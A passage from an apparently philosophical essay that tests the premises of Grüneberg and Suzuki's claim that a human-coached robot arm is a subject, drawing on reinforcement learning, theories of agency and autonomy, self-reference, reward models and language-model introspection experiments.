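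A spam filter that learns from its user gets further, because it meets all three conditions in a modest way with respect to the mail. It can put a friend's message in the junk folder, and when the user clicks "not spam", it changes how it sorts similar messages. But a simple filter treats every click as correct, even an accidental one, so it doesn't interpret the feedback. The first premise is about feedback, so the relevant comparison is how the filter handles the click.

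The coached robot does more with feedback than this. In the grid version, the effect of a signal depends on earlier signals, and the robot can misread one. If a trainer takes 1.2 seconds to react, the program attaches the praise to movements that came after the one the trainer liked. The arm may then start to favour the wrong movement, and the trainer will probably notice and object. The objection can correct the behaviour, but it doesn't change how the robot reads signals. The window stays where it was, so the program attaches the next late signal to the wrong movements too.

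The program also cannot tell whether it matched a signal to the wrong movement or the trainer changed their mind. At most, it detects that signals disagree. The third condition requires sensitivity to what the trainer meant, and the dog experiment shows that a trainer can mean each of several conflicting signals.

Grüneberg and Suzuki point out that human trainees also attach feedback to the wrong action. A violin pupil who hears "no" may relax the wrist when the teacher meant the elbow. But if the teacher says "no" again, the pupil can conclude that the wrist was never the problem, reconsider the earlier comment, or ask. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* found that people readily look for what a punishment is meant to communicate and expect learning to depend on how easily the learner can infer it. These findings are partly about what people expect, and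 real pupils often misunderstand feedback, though they can still find out that they have misunderstood it.

Language-model agents vary in whether they check a doubtful correction or ask about it, and those that do can discover a misreading. But Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* that models rarely ask for feedback, even when a task is ambiguous. Training them in simulated teaching conversations helped, and what they learned from mathematics problems carried over to coding.

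The first premise is therefore true of the grid version in Grüneberg and Suzuki's own sense of "interprets", since the program assigns signals and filters them before it changes the reward function. The premise is false if interpreting feedback requires inferring what the trainer meant or being able to discover a misreading. The rest of their argument can use only the weaker sense, and a critic can fairly object if "interprets" later means what it does for the violin pupil.

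### Who did the interpreting?

A critic might deny that the robot interprets feedback even in the weaker sense, because the engineers chose the time window and the consistency rule. On this view, the engineers did the interpreting in advance and the robot only applies their conclusions, much as a clerk with a codebook can translate a message without understanding it.

People didn't choose how they learn either. A small child connects praise with what they have just done, without having worked out that this makes sense. If getting a rule for reading feedback from elsewhere ruled out interpretation, no one would ever have interpreted anything. The objection therefore fails as a general principle, but the robot and the child still differ because the child's starting rule can change. A pupil whose teacher always comments at the end of a piece soon stops connecting the comments with the last few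 notes.

Some machines can adjust part of their reading rule too. MacGlashan and colleagues describe an earlier system, SABL, that can learn how often a trainer gives explicit praise or criticism, which affects how it should interpret silence. *Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (Su, 2026) proposes an agent that has to discover what counts as feedback. The agent acts, looks for changes in its surroundings, and then repeats or varies the action to see which changes depend on it. The designer still chose both the strategy of looking for differences and aims such as accuracy and efficiency. Something stays fixed in every such system, and presumably in people, so the useful question is how much of the reading rule a mistake can change.

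For the coached robot, the answer is none of it. A robot that learned its time window would detect that a particular trainer reacts slowly and look further back from then on. It would be sensitive to at least one kind of misreading, so the objection would have much less force against it.

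## What would make the decision the robot's own

The second premise is that the coached robot decides for itself whether and how far to change. When a trainer signals "good", the program works out from its record of recent movements which parts of the arm's reward function to raise and by how much. But the engineers wrote the rule it uses. Whether the decision is the robot's own therefore depends on what has to be its own, which could be its control of its movements, its learning, its goals or even its existence.

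The fact that engineers call the robot an "agent" does little to settle whether its decision is its own. In the symposium report *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (2026), Facal notes that AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan point out that their field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent. Philosophers usually mean something stronger by the word. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) describes the philosophers' agent as a system that things can be "up to". Premise 2, that it is up to the robot what to do with a signal, is a claim of this kind.

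### Six things "autonomous" can mean

In current discussions of AI, "autonomous" often just means working without an operator. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026), for example, defines an AI agent as autonomous if it can function with little or no human intervention after deployment. A thermostat can also run all winter without intervention. The coached robot is less autonomous than a standard learner by this measure, because someone has to watch it and send signals.

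A well-known AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig ties autonomy to experience. Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that a system that is autonomous in this sense has some independence from what its designers knew. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung combines this idea with a weaker one. A system has minimal autonomy if it can start its own activity, which a television can't, and high autonomy if it also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge. Dung's example of high autonomy is a cat, which acquires new preferences over its lifetime.

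Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, define autonomy as a system's ability to change state without a stimulus, and adaptability as its ability to change the rules by which it changes state. Grüneberg and Suzuki take their method of analysis from Floridi, but they use "autonomy" for the robot's ability to revise its reward function, which is closer to what Floridi and Sanders call adaptability. The grid version also changes without a stimulus from the trainer, because its coached reward fades during silence, but even a simple device like a kitchen timer can change state without a stimulus.

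A more demanding requirement is that a system have goals of its own. Dung suggests that real independence from outside control arguably requires them. But "goals of its own" is ambiguous, since it can mean either goals the system pursues or goals that nobody else gave it.

Enactivism, an approach to the mind that Francisco Varela and colleagues introduced in 1991, connects autonomy with staying in existence. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde describe an agent as an autonomous organisation that regulates its exchanges with its environment and so helps to sustain itself. Even a very simple cell can qualify. If it fails to regulate what passes through its membrane, it may burst, so it has something at stake in what it does.

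Kant's sense of autonomy is the most demanding. It requires a will to follow a law that it gives itself through reason. The opposite is heteronomy, which Slovaronline's dictionary entry *Autonomy heteronomy* explains as having one's will under the control of another. Someone who keeps a promise only because they fear punishment is acting heteronomously, even if nobody is forcing them at that moment.

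| What autonomy requires | Thermostat | Standard learner | Coached robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working without an operator | Yes | Yes | Partly; it moves by itself but needs a trainer | Yes, once someone gives it a task |
| Behaviour shaped by its own experience | No | Yes | Yes | Partly; much of its training material is other people's text |
| Changing without a direct prompt | No | Yes, through random exploration | Yes, through exploration and fading reward | Partly; it continues by itself, but a person usually starts it |
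| Goals of its own | No; a person chooses the set point | It pursues a goal, which its designer chose | It pursues a goal, which its designer and trainer chose | It pursues goals, which developers and users chose |
| Maintaining itself | No | No | No | No |
| Giving itself a law through reason | No | No | No | Not established |

The last entry is uncertain because a language-model agent can state a principle, argue for it and act on it, but this doesn't show whether reason or training leads the agent to follow it.

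The coached robot has no clear advantage over the standard learner in any row. They differ most in who chose the goal, and there an additional person influences the coached robot. To keep their contrast between the two machines, Grüneberg and Suzuki need a different sense of autonomy.

### Autonomy through restriction

For Grüneberg and Suzuki, a system is autonomous if its input constrains what it does without determining it. This doesn't require complete self-determination. They compare it to looking, where a person can decide where to direct their attention but not what they see there.

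Their view that the robot's autonomy depends on constraint applies a principle they call "realization by means of restriction" and trace to Kant and Floridi. The principle is a sensible account of many choices. A chess player, for example, can choose a good move only because the rules exclude most ways of moving the pieces.

The trouble is that the definition also covers the standard learner, which is supposed to be the contrast, because a reward doesn't settle what happens there either. In the earlier example of a value update, a reward of 1 led the learner to raise its estimate because the step had turned out 1.7 better than expected. Suppose a second learner receives the same reward and reaches the same next state, but had already valued the starting state at 3.7 instead of 2. Then

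δ = 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 3.7 = 0

and it changes nothing. The effect of the reward depends on what each learner has already stored, much as the effect of a "good" depends on what the coached robot has stored.

Even a thermostat can meet the definition. Many thermostats turn the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one, such as 19 and 21 degrees. At 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed last. Dependence on past states is therefore too common to make a decision a system's own.

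### Whether anything is undetermined

Grüneberg and Suzuki go further, writing that the robot has "no predefined reaction" and attributing its subjective behaviour to the "internal indeterminacy" of the way it modifies its learning. This suggests that the robot's stored states do not fully determine what it does.

The published algorithm gives little support to that. Its treatment of a signal has the form

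w′ = f(w, h, s)

where w is the current reward function, h is the record of recent movements and signals, s is the new signal and w′ is the revised reward function. The engineers fixed the rule f. The signal alone doesn't determine the revision, but the signal, the record and the current reward function together do. In the continuous version, two robots with the same weights and the same record would revise their reward functions identically after the same signal.

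The grid version may contain a small exception. Programs that fit bell-shaped curves to data sometimes start from a random guess, so two runs could give slightly different curves. Hirokawa's program may have done this, depending on how he implemented the fitting. Such variation in the calculation would have nothing to do with whether the robot had good grounds for accepting the signal.

The main source of randomness is the exploration noise in the arm's movements, which can make two robots with the same trainer develop differently. This noise affects which movements the trainer sees and judges, but not what the robot does with the judgement, which is where Grüneberg and Suzuki locate the indeterminacy.

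Suppose the noise were moved to the decision itself, so that the program tossed a coin whenever a signal arrived and accepted the signal only on heads. Nobody could predict what it would do, but the decision would be no more the robot's own than before. Dung discusses a robot that selects all its movements at random. It doesn't depend on outside intervention, but Dung doesn't count it as an agent because its behavior has no systematic purpose.

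Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also separate noise from the features that matter for agency. They sort systems into those that only react, those that have memory but follow fixed rules, and those whose own activity changes their rules. They consider this kind of rule change necessary but not sufficient for agency. Their equations for the two simpler kinds include noise as a separate term, so adding noise doesn't move a system up the hierarchy.

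The coached robot gets a mixed result on Kagan and colleagues' hierarchy. How it controls the arm changes with its activity, as it does for the standard learner. How it handles signals involves memory but follows fixed rules. Premise 2 is about the handling of signals, and there the robot does not meet a condition that Kagan and colleagues consider necessary.

Grüneberg and Suzuki might use "autonomy" to mean only that people can't predict what the robot will do. A trainer watching the arm probably can't. But the robot is a white box, so an engineer with the program and a complete log could reconstruct every revision. Under that definition, the robot would stop being autonomous as soon as someone read the log.

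Varied behaviour may still be a sign of agency. Kagan and colleagues mention artificial agents that aim to explore as many different courses of action as possible. These agents can perform as well as those that maximise reward, while their behaviour varies much more. Kagan and colleagues suggest that they could be said to have greater agency because the variety comes from an internal drive. Random interference with a machine's motors might make its behaviour look just as varied without giving it that drive.

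The premise doesn't need indeterminacy. Compatibilists hold that a decision can be someone's own even if earlier causes determined it, as long as it came about in the right way. A judge who would always reach the same verdict on the same evidence is still the author of that verdict. A bribe, a threat or a drug would undermine the judge's authorship, because these bypass or distort the judge's own assessment of the evidence.

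Compatibilists then have to say what the right way is. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* gives a very modest condition, that a free chooser must at least be the direct cause of its own behaviour. The coached robot probably meets that condition, but so does a standard learner. Slovaronline lists a more demanding one, that agents can identify with the motives behind their actions or, if they can't, act to change those motives. The robot's program changes the reward function, but never because it has found that function unacceptable. Dropping indeterminacy therefore removes the conflict with the algorithm but leaves open which causes would make the decision the robot's.

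### Learning for the sake of a goal

Patrick Butlin looks for the answer in how a system came to behave as it does. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that action is behaviour governed by thought. Dretske's conditions are that a system has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its surroundings, and that it learns to produce a certain behaviour in that state partly because of the correlation.

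A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three conditions. Red pellets put its visual system into a particular state, and because the pellets taste good, the bird learns to peck when its visual system is in that state. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with low temperature, but it fails the learning condition because its maker connected that state to the heating. A plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer also fails the learning condition.

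Daniel Dennett objected that Dretske had not made clear why the connection must come from learning rather than from evolution or design. Butlin accepts the requirement for the sake of argument, though he acknowledges that there is more to say to justify it. He objects instead that Dretske's conditions are too permissive.

His counterexample is AlexNet, a program that sorts images into 1,000 categories. It was trained through supervised learning, in which a system produces an answer, receives the correct one and adjusts itself to reduce the difference. During training, AlexNet acquired internal patterns that correlate with, for example, images of pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" because of that correlation. It meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

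According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks sensitivity to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it leads to. Its answer to one image has no effect on which image comes next. A reinforcement learner's actions affect what it encounters, and it learns by assigning value to actions that lead to later rewards. Butlin concludes that reinforcement learners are agents in a minimal sense and have goals, while supervised learners have only functions. A heart likewise has the function of pumping blood but isn't an agent.

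This account also excludes some systems that look like agents. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. Neither is a planner that gets a complete model of its environment from a programmer, because it has learned nothing. Butlin also denies that a program trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner's every move is an agent, even if the two behave identically, because instrumental value played no role in the copy's learning. Anyone who thinks agency depends on what a system can do now will find this hard to accept.

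The coached robot meets Butlin's condition because it learns to make small early swings because they lead to higher ones. But this ability comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, the part of the robot that Grüneberg and Suzuki describe as externally determined. Butlin's argument therefore supports calling the robot an agent, but not their reason for doing so.

It may even count against premise 2. The robot learns which movements to make by learning what they lead to, but it doesn't learn how to treat signals by learning what treating them that way leads to. For instance, it never learns that discarding a certain kind of praise leads to better results later. If one extends Butlin's account from outward behaviour to the handling of feedback, the swing is the robot's action, but accepting the signal is only something a part of it does, as a heart pumps blood.

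For language models, the answer depends on their training. In 2022 Butlin argued that a model that had learned only to predict text was not an agent, because its outputs during training didn't affect its later inputs. He added that a chatbot could take instrumental actions if it predicted how a user would respond, evaluated where the conversation might go and chose its words accordingly. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language-model agents on multi-step tasks, in which each command changes what the model sees next, and this can meet Butlin's condition. Such training could also teach an agent to check doubtful corrections because checking leads to better results. Its treatment of feedback would then be an action in Butlin's sense.

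### Acting for reasons, and degrees of agency

In the later paper *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that some reinforcement learners can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. These learners use a model of their environment to search through possible futures. Such a learner might predict that pushing the pendulum left will let a later push carry it to the top, and push left because of that prediction. It would then be acting on something that counts in favour of the push, given its goal.

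Dung thinks this condition is too easy to meet. The human brain also calculates the results of possible movements when it controls a hand, but the person may be unable to reflect on those calculations, and they don't seem to be the person's reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways to act for reasons.

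The coached robot doesn't qualify on either account. Its published equations include rewards, values and a rule for choosing commands, but no model for predicting where a push will take the pendulum. Its model of the trainer's approval doesn't predict what a movement will cause. The robot would also fail a recent test for agency itself. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies the essential property of agency as the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, that is, to represent what would happen if one did this or that.

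With so many possible conditions, it may be better to ask in what respects the robot is an agent than whether it is one. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) recommends treating agency as having several dimensions, each of which can be more or less developed. The five dimensions in Dung's version are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and acting for reasons.

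On this profile, the coached robot arguably has more autonomy than the standard learner, because its designer fixed less of its standard of success in advance. It has less efficacy, though, because a person supervises and corrects it. According to Dung, one system has more agency overall than another only if it is at least equal on every dimension and ahead on at least one, so neither robot has more agency overall. Coaching increases one kind of independence by reducing another, which is roughly what Grüneberg and Suzuki mean by restriction. But they can't use the profile to determine how much autonomy a system needs to count as subjective.

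### Whose standard of success?

Enactivists would say that the robot lacks something that no amount of this kind of learning can provide. For Barandiaran and colleagues, an agent must define itself as an individual, be an active source of what it does, and regulate its activity according to norms. They argue that a robot's identity usually comes from an observer or designer who treats certain parts as a unit. In the Tsukuba arm, for example, the learner controls only one of the six joints, so the other five are as much a part of its environment as the pendulum is. The engineers chose that boundary and could have drawn it elsewhere, whereas a cell produces its own membrane.

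The norms raise a similar problem. A cell that regulates itself badly may die, so it can fail regardless of anyone's opinion. An arm that lets the pendulum fall is as intact as before, and it has failed only by a standard that people set.

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) restates this objection from inside the field. Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. The paper distinguishes whether a system evaluates its own behaviour from whether the criteria for that evaluation come from the system itself.

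An image classifier doesn't evaluate itself, because it depends on people's labels to tell it whether it was right. A control system that steers towards a target does, but only by how far it is from the target at that moment. Reinforcement learners do this better because they can judge an action by its later effects, but someone else still supplies their reward function. Rafiee and Sutton acknowledge methods that loosen this dependence, such as rewarding a learner for getting better at predicting its surroundings, but conclude that full autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized".

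*Transforming Agency* (2024) makes the same objection to language models. It argues that a model that feeds its own output back into its input can partly move beyond merely reacting, especially when developers extend it with tools for acting. But the model's standards still come from training objectives that other people defined.

The trainer supplies the content of the changes to the coached robot's reward function, even though the robot makes those changes itself. If a trainer consistently praises the arm whenever the pendulum hangs motionless, the signals agree with one another and pass a consistency check, so the robot learns to keep the pendulum still. Only the reward the designer wrote beforehand might prevent this, and that also came from someone else. The check can detect a trainer's confusion but not a wrong aim pursued consistently, because the robot has no standard of its own by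 which the aim would be wrong.

Grüneberg and Suzuki could answer that people also get their standards and their ways of reading feedback from others. A violinist's idea of good tone comes largely from teachers and recordings, but a performance can still be the violinist's own. Barandiaran and colleagues could agree, since they accept that an agent may depend heavily on a community for its development.

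The violinist, however, can weigh the teacher's feedback against other concerns. A technique may hurt the violinist's wrist or spoil a piece they love. They can then reject the teacher's standard even if the teacher has been perfectly consistent. The coached robot can't do this. To have a comparable say in what it learns, it would need at least one standard that didn't come from the trainer and that could lead it to reject behavior the trainer consistently praises.

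Self-maintenance could give the robot a standard of its own. Rafiee and Sutton ask what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and suggest that it might mean preserving battery charge, intact hardware or learned competence. A robot arm that refused to learn any swing that overheated its motor would have grounds for resisting its trainer. An enactivist could still object that an engineer had merely added another rule. On this view, the robot's continued existence would have to depend on its own activity, as a cell's does.

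That seems too strict as a condition for owning a decision. A hunger striker acts against their own survival, but the decision is still theirs. Enactivists could reply that an agent can sustain more than its body. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) applies the idea of organised autonomy to purposeful systems from protocells to humans, and discusses both basic and sensorimotor autonomy. A hunger striker might be sustaining a commitment or a way of life. But if commitments can play this role, it is less clear why a machine would need a metabolism. A robot that has many learned standards and can criticise one in light of others might have enough at stake to make some decisions its own.

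The Tsukuba robot is far from that. Grüneberg and Suzuki can still defend premise 2 in their own weaker sense of autonomy, because the robot's stored states help determine what a signal changes. But a standard learner's stored states also help determine what a reward changes, so this kind of autonomy can't explain why the coached robot would be subjective and the standard learner wouldn't. That difference has to come from the robot's relation to itself or to the trainer.

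## Whether the robot relates to itself, and whether it must

When the coached robot accepts a trainer's signal, one part of its program rewrites another. Grüneberg and Suzuki call this a relation to itself, which is premise 3. They need the standard learner to lack this relation, because their sense of autonomy doesn't distinguish the two machines. But their definition of self-referentiality is easy to meet. It requires that a system operate on its own states partly free of outside control, which a laptop arguably does when it deletes old temporary files because its disk is full.

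### Five kinds of self-reference

The least demanding kind of self-relation is storage, in which a system operates on states it has stored. In monitoring, it also registers how well it is doing and adjusts. A system with a self-model represents itself, such as its body or abilities, and can use that model to predict what it will do. In self-recognition, a system represents itself as itself, not merely as an object that happens to be itself. In reflection, a system assesses its own standards and can reject them.

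A thermostat with separate thresholds for on and off has storage, because it has to keep track of whether the heating is on. It doesn't monitor its own performance. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat signals for heat all night and changes nothing about how it works.

A standard reinforcement learner monitors itself, since it uses later estimates of value to correct earlier ones. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, borrows Richard Sutton's example of a weather forecaster who uses Tuesday's forecast for Saturday to correct Monday's, without waiting to see whether it rains.

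In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot with a self-model. The robot moved its joints, compared its sensor readings with simulations of many possible bodies, and kept the simulated bodies that fitted best. After the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a new way to move. The coached robot has no such self-model, because its published equations include no description of the arm.

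A story in Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* illustrates the difference between having a self-model and recognising oneself in it. Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a tall supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and that belief was about him. But he stopped and straightened the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

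Perry then adds mirrors at the ends of the counter. He sees his reflection in one, takes it for someone else, and correctly says, "he is making a mess". He pushes his cart faster instead of stopping. A system could therefore have an accurate, constantly updated model of itself and still not recognise that the model represents itself.

Some philosophers deny that "I" is special. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2013 that the whole topic is an illusion. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* rejects that view, and Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are essential indexicals in the sense he originally meant. One could treat the shopper's mistake as an ordinary failure to realise that two descriptions fit the same person. Even then, the distinction needed here remains, because he has information about himself that isn't yet connected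 to what he does with his own cart.

The Tsukuba arm can't make the shopper's mistake, because it never has to work out whom a signal is about. Its receiver normally carries judgements of this arm's performance, and its updates affect only this arm. If someone connected the receiver to a trainer watching a different arm, the program would attach each "good" to whatever its own pendulum had just done. It couldn't represent the praise as meant for the other arm, because it has no way to represent whose swing was praised.

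People may also have some self-knowledge that doesn't require identifying themselves. Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, discusses a soldier who performs heroic deeds and then loses his memory. Such a soldier could read about the hero without realising who it was, yet still know that he himself was thirsty. Perry uses the term "primitive self-knowledge", which suits the second case. The arm's fixed connections do part of what such knowledge does, because they carry information about the arm to where it can affect the arm. This may or may not amount to knowledge.

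| Kind of self-reference | Thermostat | Standard learner | Coached robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Yes, if it has two thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring | No | Yes, through errors in its estimates | Yes, in the same way | Yes, for example by testing code it has written |
| Self-model | No | No | No | Partly; it can describe itself, but may be repeating its training |
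| Self-recognition | No | No | No | Not established; it uses "I", which isn't enough |
| Reflection | No | No | No | Not established; it can criticise its standards in words |

The coached robot and the standard learner have the same entries in every row of the table. Premise 3 can distinguish them only if the robot, by working on its evaluation model, relates to itself in some way the table doesn't cover.

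### A model of the trainer, the robot or the pendulum

Grüneberg and Suzuki argue that the robot relates to itself because the model it revises is its own. But a representation kept inside a system need not be about that system. When a tourist corrects her map of Lisbon, the map is hers, but it represents Lisbon rather than her.

The evaluation model is supposed to represent the trainer's judgement of the robot. In Hirokawa's equations, however, it assigns a number to each combination of the pendulum's angle and speed, and includes no joint positions or commands. Grüneberg and Suzuki write that if a certain joint angle received only negative feedback, the robot would stop moving the joint that far. But in the equations, approval is tied to the pendulum's angle and speed, regardless of how the arm moved to produce them.

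The trainer doesn't appear in the model either. If a second person took over the training, the program would add the new signals to the same function and keep no record that the trainer had changed. An engineer could also copy the function to another arm of the same design, where it would work just as well. The function estimates which pendulum states earn approval, but it does not represent who gives the approval or which arm moves the pendulum.

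Premise 3 has a better defence. A child whose parents praise careful drawing may come to judge her own drawings by how careful they are. She then uses what she learned about her parents' opinion as a standard for herself. The robot's evaluation model has a similar role, because the program uses it as a reward. A robot that only predicted the trainer's signals and displayed its predictions on a screen would have a model of the trainer's judgement but no new standard.

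This defence is right that the coached robot changes the standard that governs its own behaviour, which the standard learner cannot do. But unlike the child, the robot's program cannot recognise that the standard applies to it, so it modifies the standard without representing it as its own.

Developers of language models use something very similar to the evaluation model, but often put it in a separate program. They show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. A second network, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that

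P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Paul Christiano and colleagues used this kind of method in 2017 to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons.

A reward model does the same job as the coached robot's evaluation model, since both turn estimates of human approval into reward. But a language model doesn't seem to relate to itself when a separate network scores its answers, and it can run without that network after training. If developers packaged the two networks as one program, the same calculation would count as a self-relation under Grüneberg and Suzuki's definition, though the packaging shouldn't make a philosophical difference.

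Self-grading models don't avoid this difficulty, even though one network both writes and judges. In a 2024 method by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues, a language model wrote several answers to a prompt, scored each out of five, and then learned from pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. The judge reads each answer as a piece of text, and could apply the same instructions to another model's answer. It is in much the same position as Perry in front of the mirror, because its verdict is about its own work but the task doesn't require it to recognise that.

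### Self-relations that come too cheaply

If operating on one's own states were enough for a self-relation, much of the ordinary machinery of machine learning would have one. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, is a widely used method for adjusting the internal numbers of a neural network during training. For each of these numbers, the latest data call for some correction g. Adam doesn't simply apply it. It keeps two running averages,

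m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

and changes the number in proportion to m/√v (apart from a small adjustment that matters mainly at the start).

After a long run of corrections of 1, both averages are close to 1. If the next correction is −1, m drops to 0.8, so Adam continues in the old direction at 80 per cent of its previous pace. If the corrections keep alternating between 1 and −1, m stays near zero and Adam hardly moves. Adam's response therefore depends on its own history, and it discounts signals that contradict earlier ones. The continuous version of the coached robot doesn't discount such signals, at least in its published equations.

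A learner whose critic scores its actor goes further than Adam, because one part of it assesses another part's performance. The continuous version of the coached robot has this structure, but already had it before anyone added coaching.

Grüneberg and Suzuki could reply that premise 4 also requires a social relation. That wouldn't help much, because an engineer can give an ordinary actor-critic learner a button that a person presses to deliver reward. The learner would then have a self-relation through its critic and a social relation through the button.

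They might also require the system to change its own standard of success, which neither Adam nor a critic does, but even a simple thermostat could meet that requirement. Suppose an office thermostat has two buttons, "too warm" and "too cold". It shifts its set point by half a degree when most recent votes agree and ignores them when they conflict, so it revises its standard using two-valued human feedback that it has checked for consistency. Anyone who thinks the coached robot relates to itself for this reason should say the same of the thermostat. The robot's learning is much more complicated, but the extra complexity lies in controlling the pendulum.

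### Knowing that a model is one's own

Grüneberg's dissertation on Metzinger and Fichte suggests where a stronger account might come from, although the 2012 paper only cites the two philosophers. In *Being No One* (2003), Thomas Metzinger argues that there are no selves, only systems that model themselves. A human brain maintains a model of the whole person, including the body, its position and its current thoughts. The person can't recognise this as a model, because introspection can't reach the processes that construct it. Metzinger calls such a model transparent, because the person looks through it without seeing it, as one does with a clean window. The system takes itself to be what the model depicts, and Metzinger holds that the experience of being someone consists in this.

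The rubber-hand illusion shows how easily the model changes. An experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the participant's hidden real hand at the same time, and many participants begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs.

Metzinger's theory gives little support to premise 3. The coached robot's evaluation model doesn't represent the robot as a whole, or even the arm. The program can't recognise the model as a model, but only because it can't recognise anything as a model. A thermostat can't recognise its set point as a model either, for the same reason. Metzinger is also explaining experience, which Grüneberg and Suzuki leave out.

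Dieter Henrich, a German philosopher, raised a problem for this approach in a 1966 essay on Fichte. He argued against the idea that a subject becomes aware of itself by turning its attention inward and finding itself there. To recognize what it finds as itself, the subject must compare it with something it already knows about itself. The inward turn can't have produced that earlier knowledge, and without it the subject has only found another object, like the man in Perry's mirror.

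A label that reads "me" doesn't help, because the subject would still have to know that the label refers to it. Like Fichte, Henrich concluded that some acquaintance with oneself must come before any self-model.

*Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that starts with no information about its goals or abilities and learns about them by observing itself in action. From a record of its actions and the states they led to, it infers what each action requires and changes, and which goals would make sense of its behaviour. It can then explain a past action by how it contributed to a goal. Botelho and colleagues hold that an event can matter to a system itself only if the system sees itself as having goals.

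The program acquires a model of something that is in fact itself. But if its sensors delivered the record of a different program, it could presumably model that program by the same method. Henrich would say that more observation can't enable the program to recognize what it models as itself.

An engineer might answer that a model is a system's own if it has the right connections to what the system senses and does, even if the system doesn't know that it is. Bongard's four-legged robot doesn't have to work out whose body it is modelling, because the data come from its own sensors and its commands go to its own legs. Henrich could accept this as an explanation of why the robot walks successfully and still deny that the robot knows anything about itself.

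The engineer's answer seems good enough for a concept of subjectivity that leaves out experience. But it requires the robot to have a model of itself, which premise 3 doesn't provide and the coached robot doesn't have.

### Whether language models can report their own states

Language models describe themselves fluently, but they learned from text in which people describe themselves, so their fluency is weak evidence of introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released by Anthropic in 2025) sets four conditions for genuine introspection. A model's report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. The model must not have inferred that state from its own earlier output, and it must have some representation of the state itself before putting it into words.

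The last condition excludes a case in which a researcher pushes a model towards the word "love" and then asks what it is thinking about. The reply "I am thinking about love" might show only that the push worked.

To test a model, Lindsey recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes, for a word such as "bread". He then subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern specific to that word. He told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it detected anything. Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, detected the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best setting. In control trials without an injection, it never reported one.

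Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to self-recognition. He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's side of the conversation, as though the model had written it. When asked about the word in his example, the model said it was an accident. But when he had also injected the matching concept into its activations before that point, it accepted the word as intended. The model's judgement of whether a word was its own apparently depended on its earlier internal state, not only on the text. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable and that he hasn't directly demonstrated the representation his last condition requires.

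Later experiments suggest that the models can detect a disturbance but usually cannot identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. One of them, Qwen3-235B, detected up to 53.9 per cent of injections, depending on where in the network they occurred, but named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple".

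Lederman and Mahowald also asked the model about injections into another model. At many points in the network, injecting a concept made the model answer "yes" as often to this question as to the one about itself. A "yes" at those points is not evidence that the model represents the disturbance as its own. At other points, the model answered "yes" more often about itself. This result is more interesting for self-recognition, although at one of these points the model also agreed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

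Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models detect interference with their activations or only that something is odd. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B often classified these trials as interference with its activations too, even when it could choose "textual manipulation" instead. Singh and colleagues point out that a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number crossed a threshold, and be accurate without introspecting.

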